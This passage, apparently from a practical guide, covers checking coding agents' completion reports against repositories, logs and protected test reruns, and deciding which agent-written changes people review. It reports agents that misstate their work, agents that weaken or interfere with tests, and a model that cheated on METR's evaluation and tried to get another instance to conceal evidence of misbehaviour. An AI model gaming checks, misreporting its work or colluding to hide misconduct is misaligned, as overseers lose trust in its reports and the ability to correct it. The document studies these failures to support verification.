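Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of about 48% of their cases of inaccurate self-reporting. Causes can overlap, since a model trained to please a grader might become quicker to draw optimistic conclusions without any intent to deceive. For the developer, the cause mainly affects which remedy could work. Asking the agent to name the commit it tested may prevent a mix-up between versions, but does little against an agent that invents its evidence.

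### What a report is still good for

An admission of failure appears more reliable than a claim of success. In *AgentSWE*, 9 of 40 reports of completion conflicted with the records, but none of the 21 reports that admitted a shortfall did. If both kinds were equally reliable, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. With only 21 admissions, however, the true error rate for them could still be as high as 13%. The reports also came from only five models, so they are less informative than 61 unrelated reports would be.

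The other studies can't confirm the result because Smyth and colleagues and Advani looked for admissions only in runs they already knew had fallen short, so every admission they counted had to be true. But the pattern makes sense if training rewards apparent success, because an agent would then gain nothing by inventing a failure.

Admitting that work is incomplete doesn't make the rest of it better. Agents that disclosed an incomplete review missed 77% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 58% for those that falsely claimed a complete one. But the disclosures give the developer a reason to keep looking. An admission can also understate the quality of the code, as with the *FeatureArc* stages that passed the hidden tests after the agent's own last test had failed.

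A developer can therefore act right away when an agent admits a gap. If the agent working on the CSV button reports that it couldn't log in as a second company, the developer knows which acceptance criterion is still open and can supply the login. Finding the same gap would take much longer if the agent had reported that everything works.

Claims of success are useful as a list of things to check, especially when they are specific. A developer can confirm or refute "I exported 40 filtered invoices from commit 3f9a and counted 40 rows" in a minute, but "the export works correctly" doesn't identify anything specific to check. The developer can also compare the report with the acceptance criteria to find any it omits. In more than a quarter of the incomplete runs in the reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, the agent didn't falsely claim full coverage but left out the files it never opened.

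## Checking a completion claim without relying on the agent

Asking an agent whether it is sure its work is done only produces another report from the agent. In an independent check, the agent that did the work neither produces nor reports the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) requires such a check for every task. An agent's own report can move its work only to "outcome ready", and completing the task requires evidence from outside the agent. In a set of 1,750 runs that Jarmak describes, one model submitted work in all of its runs, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

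### One report, four claims

Suppose the developer comes back to the CSV job and finds this work report: "The export is merged into main, including the fix for commas in customer names. I added a database index on invoice dates. The new version is live and healthy. The export respects the active filters." (A database index is a lookup structure that speeds up searches.)

The developer can check it in four steps:

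1. Split the report into claims that could be true or false separately.
2. For each claim, name an observation that would come out differently if the claim were false.
3. Make that observation in the system that holds the fact, such as the repository, the database or the running service.
4. Confirm that the observation concerns the right version of the code and the conditions in the claim.

| Claim | Where to look | What settles it |
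|---|---|---|
| The comma fix is in main | The repository | Whether main contains the commit with the fix |
| The index exists | The production database | The database's own list of indexes on the invoices table |
| The new version is live and healthy | The running service | Which commit it is running, as well as its health status |
| The export respects the filters | The running app | Filter 60 invoices down to 40 by date, export them, and compare the invoice numbers |

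In this invented case, main doesn't contain the comma fix because the agent pushed it to the pull request's branch at 2:30, after a colleague had merged the pull request at 2:10. Anyone who checked only the branch would have found the fix there and believed the claim.

The production database doesn't have the index either. The agent's code creates the index when it creates the invoices table, which worked on the agent's machine, where the database started out empty, but the production table has existed for years. Yang and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which new, rebuilt and recovered tables all needed the same indexes. The agent's tests passed and it reported "All tasks complete", but the code exited before adding the indexes if a table already had a key made of several columns.

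In another of their cases, an agent added calls to create missing tables and assured the user that the tables would exist. The routine they called discarded every database command because each began with a comment. Someone reading the diff would have seen sensible calls in the right places, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared.

The other two claims hold. The service is healthy and is running the latest commit on main, although that version still splits "Lopez, Grant & Co." into two columns. The exported file contains the right 40 invoices, at least for the date filter.

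Settling the version first helps, because every other result applies only to the version tested. If the agent now merges the comma fix, the developer will have tested the filters only on the code from before the fix. Jarmak ties each verdict to the version of the work, the version of the checker and the environment of the run. A developer may reasonably decide that a small new commit can't affect an old result, but should recognize that this is a guess.

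Few people will check every claim in fifteen reports this way. Yang and colleagues suggest concentrating on the claims that determine what someone accepts, merges, deploys or builds on. Less consequential errors, such as a wrong file count, can often wait.

They also propose that, to make checking easier, agents state the version, the conditions, the supporting record and whatever remains unchecked for each claim of success. For example, the agent whose plugin hung could have reported that it had tested startup only with a simulated client. Nobody has yet measured whether such reports change what developers accept.

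### Rerunning the tests out of the agent's reach

The claim that all tests pass is the easiest to check by machine. A checking service copies the exact commit onto a fresh machine and installs only the project's declared dependencies. It then replaces the test files and test settings with copies from a branch the agent can't write to, runs all the tests, and stores the result where the agent can't edit it. Ordinary CI does much of this, but it usually runs the test files in the proposed change, so a test the agent weakened will still pass.

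The rerun shows that these tests pass on this commit in this environment. This is enough to catch an agent that ran only some of the tests, forgot to commit a file, or relied on a package that was only on its own machine. It doesn't cover new behavior that has no protected test, so the 25-invoice export could pass. And if the agent had a good reason to change an old test, the rerun will fail and someone has to decide which version is right.

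Protecting the test files also doesn't protect the whole test, because the tests run the code that the agent changed. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines this problem. The main part of the study covers 118 attempts by two small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, at 31 repair tasks. An attempt counted as a supported completion only if the agent edited the code, declared the work finished, and passed two named checks on the final version, during the session and again afterwards.

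Gao's counts add up to 33 such completions, but they don't give a success rate for agents in general, because Gao chose tasks where a change could interfere with its own testing, and different groups of attempts had different instructions and limits. The study is useful for its individual cases, which Gao analyzed by changing one piece of code at a time.

Some of the interference was obvious. While repairing pytest, one agent deleted a return statement from a neighboring function. Pytest uses that function at startup, so it crashed before running any tests. In a similar case in the web framework Django, the agent claimed a fix even though neither of its two test suites had started. Rerunning the tests catches both cases because neither run produces a passing result.

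A case involving Django's output was much harder to catch. Programs often hold text in a buffer before sending it on, and a flush command sends it immediately. Django's output wrapper had a flush command that did nothing. The official test writes text, calls flush, writes more text, and then checks whether a flush ever reached the underlying output.

Qwen left the broken flush command alone and made every write trigger a flush instead. The test and the other official checks that Gao had selected passed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit command, Qwen's version failed, while the official fix and Devstral's version passed. Qwen's change also caused a crash with outputs that accept text but have no flush command. Those outputs had worked before.

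A developer might try to catch such cases by running the test on the old code as well, since a test that passes without the change is not evidence that the change works. This is a good habit. Gao searched 2,283 recorded solutions and confirmed five cases where the agent had written a script that passed on the unrepaired code because the script replaced part of the real program with a simulation. But this check would not have distinguished Qwen's change from a correct repair, because the flush test failed on the old code and passed with both.

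To catch it, the test has to show that the operation produced the evidence. For the CSV button, a test that looks for a file in the downloads folder could pass because an earlier step left one there. Emptying the folder just before the click prevents this.

Most developers can start more simply, by running the whole test suite. In two of Gao's groups, all 12 attempts failed the existing broader tests, including four in which the agent had passed its two named checks and declared the work finished.

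### When an agent games the tests

The agents in the flush case seem to have passed a test by accident. An agent can also look for the answers deliberately, which makes even a very careful measurement hard to interpret. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

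METR detected more cheating from this model than from any public model it had tested in the same setup. In some tasks, the model submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
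|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting a cheat as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR adds that the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says its conclusions didn't change as a result.

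These were test tasks, and an agent writing a CSV export for a developer has less reason to look for hidden answers. But the first exploit shows a weakness in any service that runs an agent's code beside secret tests and returns the output to the agent. The code can read the tests and print what it finds. Returning only "pass" or "fail" limits what the code can leak, but it also tells an honest agent less about what went wrong.

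### Comparing the report with the session log

Rerunning tests doesn't check claims like "I compared all 14 files" or "the fault was in the audio component". A reviewer may be able to check these against the session log, which a model can read faster than a person.

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check an agent's report against its log. It uses GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and receives the complete report and the log up to that point, but not the user's later complaints. It breaks the report into claims and looks for the four kinds of false claim in the researchers' classification. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives its reasons with excerpts from the log.

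For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods against human annotations of 2,356 claims from 409 reports:

| On unfaithful claims | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of flagged claims that were unfaithful) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall (share of unfaithful claims that it flagged) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
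| False alarms (share of faithful claims that it flagged) | 2.24% | 4.17% |

In round numbers, FaithDetector found 420 of the 480 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, while the plain request found 290 and raised 78.

One agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the difference and the plain request didn't. FaithDetector could also be too strict. It flagged a claim that installing a project's packages had created a file, because the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the file had been missing before, the installation had succeeded, and installing normally creates that file.

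A team would probably get worse results in daily use, because the scoring excluded claims that the records could neither confirm nor refute, and real reports include such claims. The researchers acknowledge that their annotations may contain some of the same errors as the detector. Nobody has tested the detector on remote agents.

### Why the same detector does worse on better agents

As with alerts for stalled sessions, the rarer the problem, the larger the share of flags that are false. FaithDetector's 90.93% precision comes from a sample in which about one claim in five was unfaithful. With more careful agents, only 5% of claims might be unfaithful, or 50 out of 1,000. FaithDetector would correctly flag about 43 of those 50, but it would also flag 2.24% of the 950 faithful claims, or about 21. Only 43 of its 64 flags would then be right, a precision of about 67%.

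| Share of claims that are unfaithful | Precision, FaithDetector | Precision, plain request | Unfaithful claims that FaithDetector misses, per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5% (as in the sample) | 91% | 79% | 27 |
| 5% | 67% | 43% | 7 |
| 1% | 28% | 13% | 1 |

As agents make fewer false claims, more of a detector's flags are false alarms as a share of the total, and an unflagged claim is more likely to be true. A team that tests a detector on its worst sessions will therefore find it less precise on ordinary ones. The table holds recall and the false-alarm rate constant as agents improve, but they may change, since the remaining false claims could be the subtle ones.

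Teams could send flagged claims back to the agent for correction before a person sees the report. Yang and colleagues suggest this as an experiment but haven't run it. They also warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector might teach them to evade it.

### A true report of work nobody would merge

Comparing an agent's report with its log only checks whether the report is accurate, so bad work can pass. Suppose an agent reports, "I exported the 25 invoices shown on the page and the file has 25 rows." The log confirms this, but the customer has 40 invoices, so the file is missing 15. An agent can also truthfully report that all tests pass on code that the maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, would reject.

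METR (2026) measured that second gap in a study published in March. Four active maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without being told who or what had written them. The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which hidden tests check whether a patch fixes a real reported issue. The agents used five models, released between mid-2024 (the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 2025 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

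Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that rate as the maximum, so a model scored 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. On that scale, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

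Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Maintainers rejected other patches because they broke other code or didn't fix the issue, even though they had passed the tests. Test failures were much more reliable than passes. When maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, they found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

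METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. But the agents got only one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise after review, so METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because they increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, shows what work can remain after code passes its tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. All four needed better tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers'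 tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing pull request, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the tasks, but it calls this estimate very rough.

Newer models may well do better on both counts. Some benchmarks now try to include the maintainer's judgment in the score. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks for which maintainers defined "blockers", problems that would stop them from merging a patch. A solution passes only if it has none. Epoch AI explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric covering things like regressions and the project's conventions. Cognition found that even the most capable models of the time struggled, but it sells a coding agent and has an interest in showing the problem is hard.

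A team can use this idea without the benchmark by listing its own blockers and having a person or a model check for them. For the CSV button, the blockers might be access to another company's invoices and a duplicate of the app's existing filter code.

### Asking a second model

A second model can read the specification and the diff and look for problems that no test covers. For example, it might flag that the export uses the function that fetches only one page of results. It can also run the app, which makes its findings easier to verify. Its specific objections are useful because someone can check them, but its approval is weaker evidence because it may share the first model's mistakes.

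A reviewing model may catch far fewer errors than expected if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. As an invented example, suppose an agent's work contains a serious error in 20 tasks out of 100, and the reviewer catches 70% of errors when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Six bad results get through. If half of the 20 errors instead come from a misreading that both models tend to make, the reviewer misses those ten and catches seven of the other ten. Then 13 bad results get through, and the reviewer's catch rate is 35% rather than 70%.

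There is a little direct evidence that models share errors. One of Gao's tasks concerned the part of pytest that retrieves a recorded warning. The code accepted any warning of the requested type or a more specific type. Qwen and Devstral, which come from different companies, both changed it to require an exact match, so a request for any warning no longer found a "user warning". Both passed their named checks and declared the work finished. When Gao gave them larger limits, both wrote the identical patch again.

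This is a single task, and both models were writing code rather than reviewing it. Still, a reviewer that would have written the same line seems unlikely to object to it. In the case of the chat app with the hidden copy button, two more instances of the same model defended the agent's mistake, which is closer to a real review. Neither case shows how often this happens or how much a team gains by choosing a reviewer model from another company.

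High agreement between models can also be misleading, because two graders that approve everything always agree but catch no errors. In an example from Jarmak, two graders each approve 90 of the same 100 items, and they agree on 90 items. Graders who approve that often would agree on 82 by chance.

What the agent writes may also influence the reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite Advani's finding that models acting as judges can rely on confident closing language. They also cite an experiment where persuasive answers with no real content won less than 1% of comparisons, so confidence alone doesn't fool every judge. More worryingly, METR's June evaluation describes incidents, shared by OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

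One precaution is to give the reviewer the specification, the code and the protected test results, but not the agent's report. The reviewer can write down what the feature should do before reading the code. This follows from Konstantinou's finding that tests written after faulty code tend to repeat its faults, although none of these studies tried it with reviewers.

A model's explanation needs separate checking even when the model has good evidence. Gao gave two models the records of 16 test checks, sometimes incomplete, and asked what the records established. The verdict was correct in all 122 usable answers, but the models misreported a fact in 16 of them and claimed more than the records allowed in another 11. A developer reading such a review could safely act on the verdict and still learn something false about the code.

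The most practical way to check whether a reviewing model helps is to test it on old work. DoorDash, the delivery company, runs its review agent on past pull requests and checks whether the agent finds real problems that a person would act on. The company warns that simpler measures, such as how often engineers accept the agent's comments, can make a reviewer look useful when it isn't. A team with a year of merged changes and later bug fixes has most of what it needs to run the same test.

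### What checking costs

If a person receives fifteen reports a day with six claims each and needs two minutes to check a claim, checking all 90 takes three hours, which is more than most people will spend. If 5% of the claims are unfaithful, FaithDetector would flag about six, which would take 12 minutes to check. About four of those six would be unfaithful. The detector would miss one unfaithful claim roughly every two days.

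If a fifth of the claims are unfaithful, following up the flags takes about 35 minutes a day, and the detector misses two or three false claims. Following up the flags takes a small fraction of the time that checking everything would, and this comparison doesn't depend much on the two-minute figure, which is a guess.

The computing cost is less clear. A log detector has to read everything relevant that the agent did. Yang and colleagues used one of the most capable models available but don't report what it cost to run. Rerunning the tests means repeating the setup and the whole suite. Some test failures will also be false alarms, like those Samsara's engineers spent time retrying.

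These checks mostly take machine time, which matters less with remote agents. If a 40-minute test rerun happens while the developer is in a meeting, they won't notice a delay. The developer's attention is scarcer, so an automatic check is worthwhile if it saves more minutes of human checking than its false alarms add. Whether to merge a change after a clean result without a person reading it is a separate decision about risk.

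Several of the most useful checks don't need a model. A short script can check whether main contains a commit, which commit the service is running, and which indexes the database has. In the invented report, that script would have found both false claims in seconds.

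## Choosing which finished changes a person reviews

Automatic checks can save a developer hours of verifying reports, but someone may still have to read the code. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* describes a common bottleneck in which senior reviewers switch between several large AI-assisted changes a day.

One response is to accept less work. *The Final Bottleneck* gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust. A team that wants to keep all its agents running will instead merge some changes that nobody has read closely, and must choose which ones.

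### A rule for ranking changes

A reviewer's time does the most good where each minute prevents the largest expected loss:

expected loss avoided per minute = p × d × L / t

Here p is the chance that the change contains a defect, d is the chance that the reviewer finds it, L is what the defect would cost if it got through, and t is the review time in minutes. Suppose two changes are waiting and the reviewer finds 60% of defects in either:

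| Change | p | d | L | t | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation edit | 0.30 | 0.6 | $100 | 5 min | $3.60 |
| Login change | 0.05 | 0.6 | $20,000 | 30 min | $20.00 |

A reviewer should read the login change first, even though the documentation edit is six times as likely to be wrong. In an hour, the reviewer could read twelve such documentation edits and avoid an expected loss of $216, or read the login change and then six documentation edits and avoid $708.

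The rule also determines when to stop reviewing. If an engineer's minute costs $2, the documentation edit is still worth reading when there is time. If its chance of a defect were 10% instead of 30%, it would score $1.20 and wouldn't be worth reading.

A reviewer can also stop partway through a change. Suppose the first ten minutes on the login change give the reviewer a 40% chance of finding a defect, and another 20 minutes raise that to 60%. The first ten minutes are worth $40 a minute and the next 20 are worth $10 a minute, so a reviewer with another change worth $15 a minute should switch to it after the first ten.

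### Which inputs are hard to estimate

Review time is the easiest input to estimate, because a team can measure it. The chance of a defect is harder to estimate, but a rough figure is enough in this example, because the login change would stay ahead unless that chance fell below about 0.9%.

Estimates of a defect's cost can be wrong by much more, because the average may depend on rare disasters. If 98 of every 100 login defects cost $1,000 and the other two cost $951,000, the average is $20,000. But a team that has seen only ten login defects has probably never seen an expensive one. It would estimate L at $1,000, calculate a score of $1 a minute, and read the documentation edit first.

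L should also include only the loss that review prevents. If a later test would catch the defect before release, L is just the work of fixing it later. Ball, in *Joy & Curiosity #97*, argues that agents make bugs faster to find and fix, so teams should reconsider how many they will tolerate. Faster repair lowers L for a broken button that someone can fix within the hour, but lowers it much less for an export that gives customers other companies' invoices, because nobody can take those files back.

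The chance d that a reviewer finds a defect varies with the person and the kind of defect. If d is similar for every change, it doesn't affect the order. But a defect that reviewers almost never spot gets a low score however serious it is, and the team should look for a test that catches it instead.

### Signals that stand in for the inputs

Nobody will estimate four numbers for every pull request, so teams use signals they can read off automatically.

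| Signal | Mainly informs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched | L | A file with a harmless name can control access to private data |
| Size | t, and p to some extent | One changed line can disable a login check |
| Failed or missing checks | p | A failure may have nothing to do with the change |
| Departure from the task | p | A necessary repair may lie outside the assignment |
| The agent's stated confidence | p | An agent may be equally sure of good and bad work |

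Of the signals that are easy to check, the files a change touches are probably the best guide to how much harm a mistake would do. Ball, in *Joy & Curiosity #71*, adjusts how thoroughly he tests a change to its "blast radius", or how much of the system a mistake could damage. He then spot-checks the code and asks how the change stores data, whether it limits future changes, whether it is secure, and whether it touches functionality he hadn't considered.

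Searching for security words flags many changes that aren't about security. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched the titles and descriptions of agents' pull requests for about 35 such terms, then checked all 2,598 matches by hand. Only half were about security. Every match for "CVE", the label for publicly listed vulnerabilities, was about security, but only 13% to 37% of matches for "patch", "compliance" and "token" were.

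If a check fails, the work should usually go back to the agent before a person spends time on it. Missing checks need more care, because a pull request whose tests never ran can show no failures.

Comparing the changed files with the assignment can catch a straying agent during a run, and it also helps identify which finished changes need review. If the agent that built the CSV button also edited the login code, a person should read that edit even if everything else is routine.

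An agent's stated confidence is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the changes it calls 90% likely to be right are right. The decision to submit work is also a crude signal of confidence. The model in Jarmak's example submitted every time, so this signal didn't help distinguish the 44% of runs it had solved from the rest.

That result doesn't cover the percentages agents give for how certain they are, but a team can check those on its own agents. If an agent marks 50 changes as 90% certain and 35 hold up, its 90% means 70%. The percentages could still help rank changes for review if those marked 60% fail more often than those marked 90%. Neither the percentages nor the agent's own tests will show that the agent misread the prompt.

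### Predicting how much review a change will need

Several researchers have tried to use such signals to make a prediction when a pull request opens. Three studies from 2026 use AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests. Siddiq and colleagues found that its agent-written pull requests date from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, so they come from older agents.

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,707 pull requests by agents such as Codex, Devin and Copilot. Dao and colleagues counted each pull request's reviews and comments and labeled the top 20% as high-effort. They trained a model to predict which pull requests would get that label from features available at the start, including the lines added and deleted, the number and types of files, the programming language, the length of the description, and whether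 it contained a plan.

The model reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.96 on later pull requests. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen high-effort pull request higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Ranking by size alone did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.93. On repositories left out of training, the model's AUC fell to 0.83 and that of size alone fell to 0.65. Siddiq and colleagues found that 22 of the collection's 2,807 repositories supply half of the agents' pull requests, and one supplies 8,913. The test on later pull requests therefore probably consisted largely of repositories that were also in the training data. A team that uses the model on its own code should expect an AUC closer to 0.83 until it retrains the model.

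A team that reviewed only the 20% of pull requests the model ranked highest would find 69% of the high-effort ones, compared with 20% if it chose at random. The model missed some small changes that looked safe but stalled when the agent couldn't handle subjective feedback.

A model can also have a high AUC even when most of the changes it flags are false positives. Among pull requests of fewer than 51 lines, the AUC was 0.96, but only 3.5% of the model's top-ranked fifth were high-effort, because very few pull requests of that size were high-effort.

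Dao and colleagues recommend flagging pull requests with more than 500 added lines and quickly rejecting complex ones that have no plan. Agents that included a plan were less likely to abandon a pull request after feedback. But the researchers detected plans by searching for phrases such as "plan:" and "steps:", which an agent could easily learn to add without planning any better.

### Predicting whether a change will be accepted

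*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) covers pull requests by people as well as agents. Its best model had an F1 score of 0.958 at predicting which ones maintainers would merge. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, so this looks excellent.

But maintainers had merged 91.8% of the pull requests, so always guessing "merged" would give an F1 score of 0.957. The published figures imply that in a set of 1,000 pull requests, the model would correctly identify about three of the 82 rejected ones. Its AUC of 0.68 is a fairer summary, because it shows that the model ranks pull requests better than chance but not well enough to be the only basis for a decision.

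It did worse at predicting effort. Information available when a pull request was opened explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. This is consistent with Dao and colleagues' result, because picking out the busiest fifth is easier than predicting an exact number. Time to merge also depends on factors such as whether a reviewer is on holiday. Pansuriya and colleagues recommend using such models only as advice.

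Predicting rejection might matter most for pull requests about security, and Siddiq and colleagues tried to do this for those written by agents. They confirmed by hand that 1,293 pull requests were about security. Maintainers merged 61.5% of the 1,130 that had closed, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests.

Size, measured by the length of the pull request's description, explained most of that gap. Among pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions, maintainers merged the security ones just as often as the rest. Among those with the longest descriptions, they merged 53.4% of the security ones and 60.2% of the rest.

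The best model tested for finding rejected security pull requests had an F1 score of 0.64. It would flag about 212 of the 339 pull requests in the test set to catch 110 of the 130 that maintainers rejected, which saves little reading. The researchers think rejection also depends on things outside the text, such as a project's habits and the reviewer's expertise.

### Why effort and acceptance don't measure harm

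The three models learned from how many comments a pull request received or whether a maintainer rejected and closed it, not from whether it contained defects. These studies count a change as low-effort and accepted if a reviewer approves it without comment, even if it later exposes customer data.

Merging is weak evidence of quality in this collection. Dao and colleagues found that 28.3% of the agents' pull requests merged within a minute of opening. Nobody can read much code in a minute, so either the developer had already looked at the work elsewhere or nobody examined it carefully. Rejection is also ambiguous. In the same repositories, maintainers merged 79.2% of security pull requests written by people, and the agents' lower rate could reflect worse code, larger changes or more suspicious reviewers.

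In the ranking rule, predicted effort mainly estimates t. A higher t lowers a change's priority unless p or L also rises, so a team that reviews the highest-effort changes first may be using the prediction backwards. Dao and colleagues had a different aim. They wanted to stop low-quality pull requests that take a lot of effort to review from using up maintainers' time. Predicted rejection is weak evidence about p. To predict harm, a team would need to train on changes it later had to revert or repair, and on how much harm each one caused.

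### How Cloudflare sorts changes by machine

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, uses AI to review every change and judge how serious any problems are. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system as of April 2026. It runs in CI on merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests, whether a person or an agent wrote them.

1. **Filtering.** The software removes files that would waste the reviewers' attention, such as generated code and automatic lists of package versions. It keeps database migrations, which change how a database is organized, even when a tool generated them.
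2. **Choosing a tier.** A change of up to ten lines gets one general reviewer, and a change of up to 100 lines gets a few. Larger changes get every specialist, as does any change to more than 50 files or to a file whose path sounds security-related.
3. **Reviewing.** Up to seven specialists work in parallel, covering security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, company rules, and the instruction files that coding agents read. Each prompt lists what to ignore as well as what to flag. For example, the security reviewer ignores theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions. Every finding is critical, a warning or a suggestion.
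4. **Judging.** A coordinator, running on a more capable model, merges duplicates and drops nitpicks, speculation and false alarms. When it is unsure, it reads the source code.
5. **Deciding.** The coordinator posts one comment and follows fixed rules for the result.

| What remains after judging | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only suggestions | Approve |
| Some warnings but no risk to the live service | Approve with comments |
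| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier approval by the system |
| Anything critical, or a risk to the live service | Request changes and block the merge |

An engineer can override a block by commenting "break glass". When the author pushes new commits, the system reviews the change again and checks whether its earlier findings still apply.

Assigning a tier by file path is a simple way to estimate L, but it has the weakness described earlier. Suppose an agent built the CSV button in 80 lines, all in files named after invoices. The change would go to the middle tier, where the security reviewer might not see it, even though the export code controls whose invoices a user can download.

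Cloudflare published these figures for 10 March to 9 April 2026:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Merge requests | 48,095 |
| Reviews, including repeats | 131,246 |
| Median time per review | 3 minutes 39 seconds |
| Average cost per review | $1.19 |
| Findings | 159,103 |
| "Break glass" overrides | 288 (0.6% of merge requests) |

A machine review at $1.19 costs less than a minute of the engineer's time in the earlier example, so there is little reason to ration it. Cloudflare writes of "impressive accuracy" but gives no rate of false alarms or missed defects, so the figures don't show whether the reviews are right. It also doesn't report how many merges the system blocked, how many findings engineers acted on, or whether incidents became rarer.

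The low override rate is weaker evidence than it seems. The system leans toward approval, and engineers have no need to override an approval. If the system had blocked 2,000 merge requests, 288 overrides would be 14% of them. Engineers can also dismiss a finding by replying "won't fix", which doesn't count as an override. A team that adopts this design for remote agents should make sure an agent can't write that reply.

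The total number of findings may count one problem several times, because the system repeats unfixed findings at each new review. The breakdown by specialist adds up to about 145,000, and Cloudflare doesn't explain why this differs from the total. Cloudflare also says the security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but its own table lists 8.6% for code quality.

Cloudflare doesn't present its AI review system as a replacement for human review. It says the AI reviewers regularly struggle with tasks such as judging whether a change takes the design in the right direction, noticing when it breaks other systems that depend on the changed code, and finding bugs that appear only with particular timing. A person's time is probably best spent on changes that are likely to have these problems, including some that the AI reviewers approve.

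### Auditing what nobody reviewed

A team that reviews only flagged changes learns how many flags were false, but not how many defects passed without a flag. To estimate that, someone has to review a random sample of the changes that went through automatically. The sample has to be random because a person choosing what to audit would tend to pick changes that look suspicious and miss defects in the ones that don't.

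A clean sample proves less than most people expect. If a share q of the accepted changes are defective, the chance of finding no defects in n audits is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%, and it is close to 3/n:

| Audits with no defects found | Defect rate could still be up to | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 20 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 hours |
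| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 hours |

At 200 automatically accepted changes a day, roughly the pace of the claude.ai sprint, a 5% defect rate would mean ten defective changes a day. The table also assumes that auditors find every defect. If they find only 60%, the defect rate could still be as high as about 8% after 60 clean audits.

A team can audit the riskiest changes more heavily if it corrects for this when estimating the overall defect rate. Suppose billing code accounts for 5% of accepted changes. The team audits 25 billing changes and finds two defects (8%), then audits 50 others and finds one (2%). Weighting each rate by its group's share of accepted changes gives an overall estimate of 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.3%. Pooling the audits would give three defects in 75, or 4%, which is too high because billing changes are overrepresented. The ranking rule also uses the separate rates for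 p.

Jarmak adds that a record of clean results applies only to the setup that produced it. If a team changes the model or the prompts halfway through its 60 audits, it can't simply combine the results from both halves. Some failures are also so rare and serious that a team will never collect enough audits to rule them out. Jarmak argues that even a spotless record isn't enough reason to stop having a person review changes that could cause such failures.

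Flagging more changes doesn't avoid the problem. Anthropic reported 30,000 merges a day for September. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless changes would raise about 300 false alarms a day, which would take 100 hours to read at 20 minutes each.

### Should routine human review end?

Some developers think choosing what to review is a temporary problem. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, Yegge (2026) predicts that human code review will be "completely done and gone" by next year. He expects it to remain only as a formality at companies that must comply with SOC 2, an auditing standard for how businesses protect customers' data.

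Yegge's argument is mainly about speed. O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code* quotes him comparing reading code to being in a car race when you have "parked your car and opened the hood". The volume of work also supports his argument. He estimates that a decent online game takes many tens of thousands of agent sessions. Reviewing 30,000 of them for 20 minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. According to LinearB's podcast notes, he pushes code straight to the main version without traditional CI.

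Yegge is describing his own game, however, and most of the harm falls on him when it breaks. If a company does the same with its billing system, much of the harm falls on customers who never agreed to the risk.

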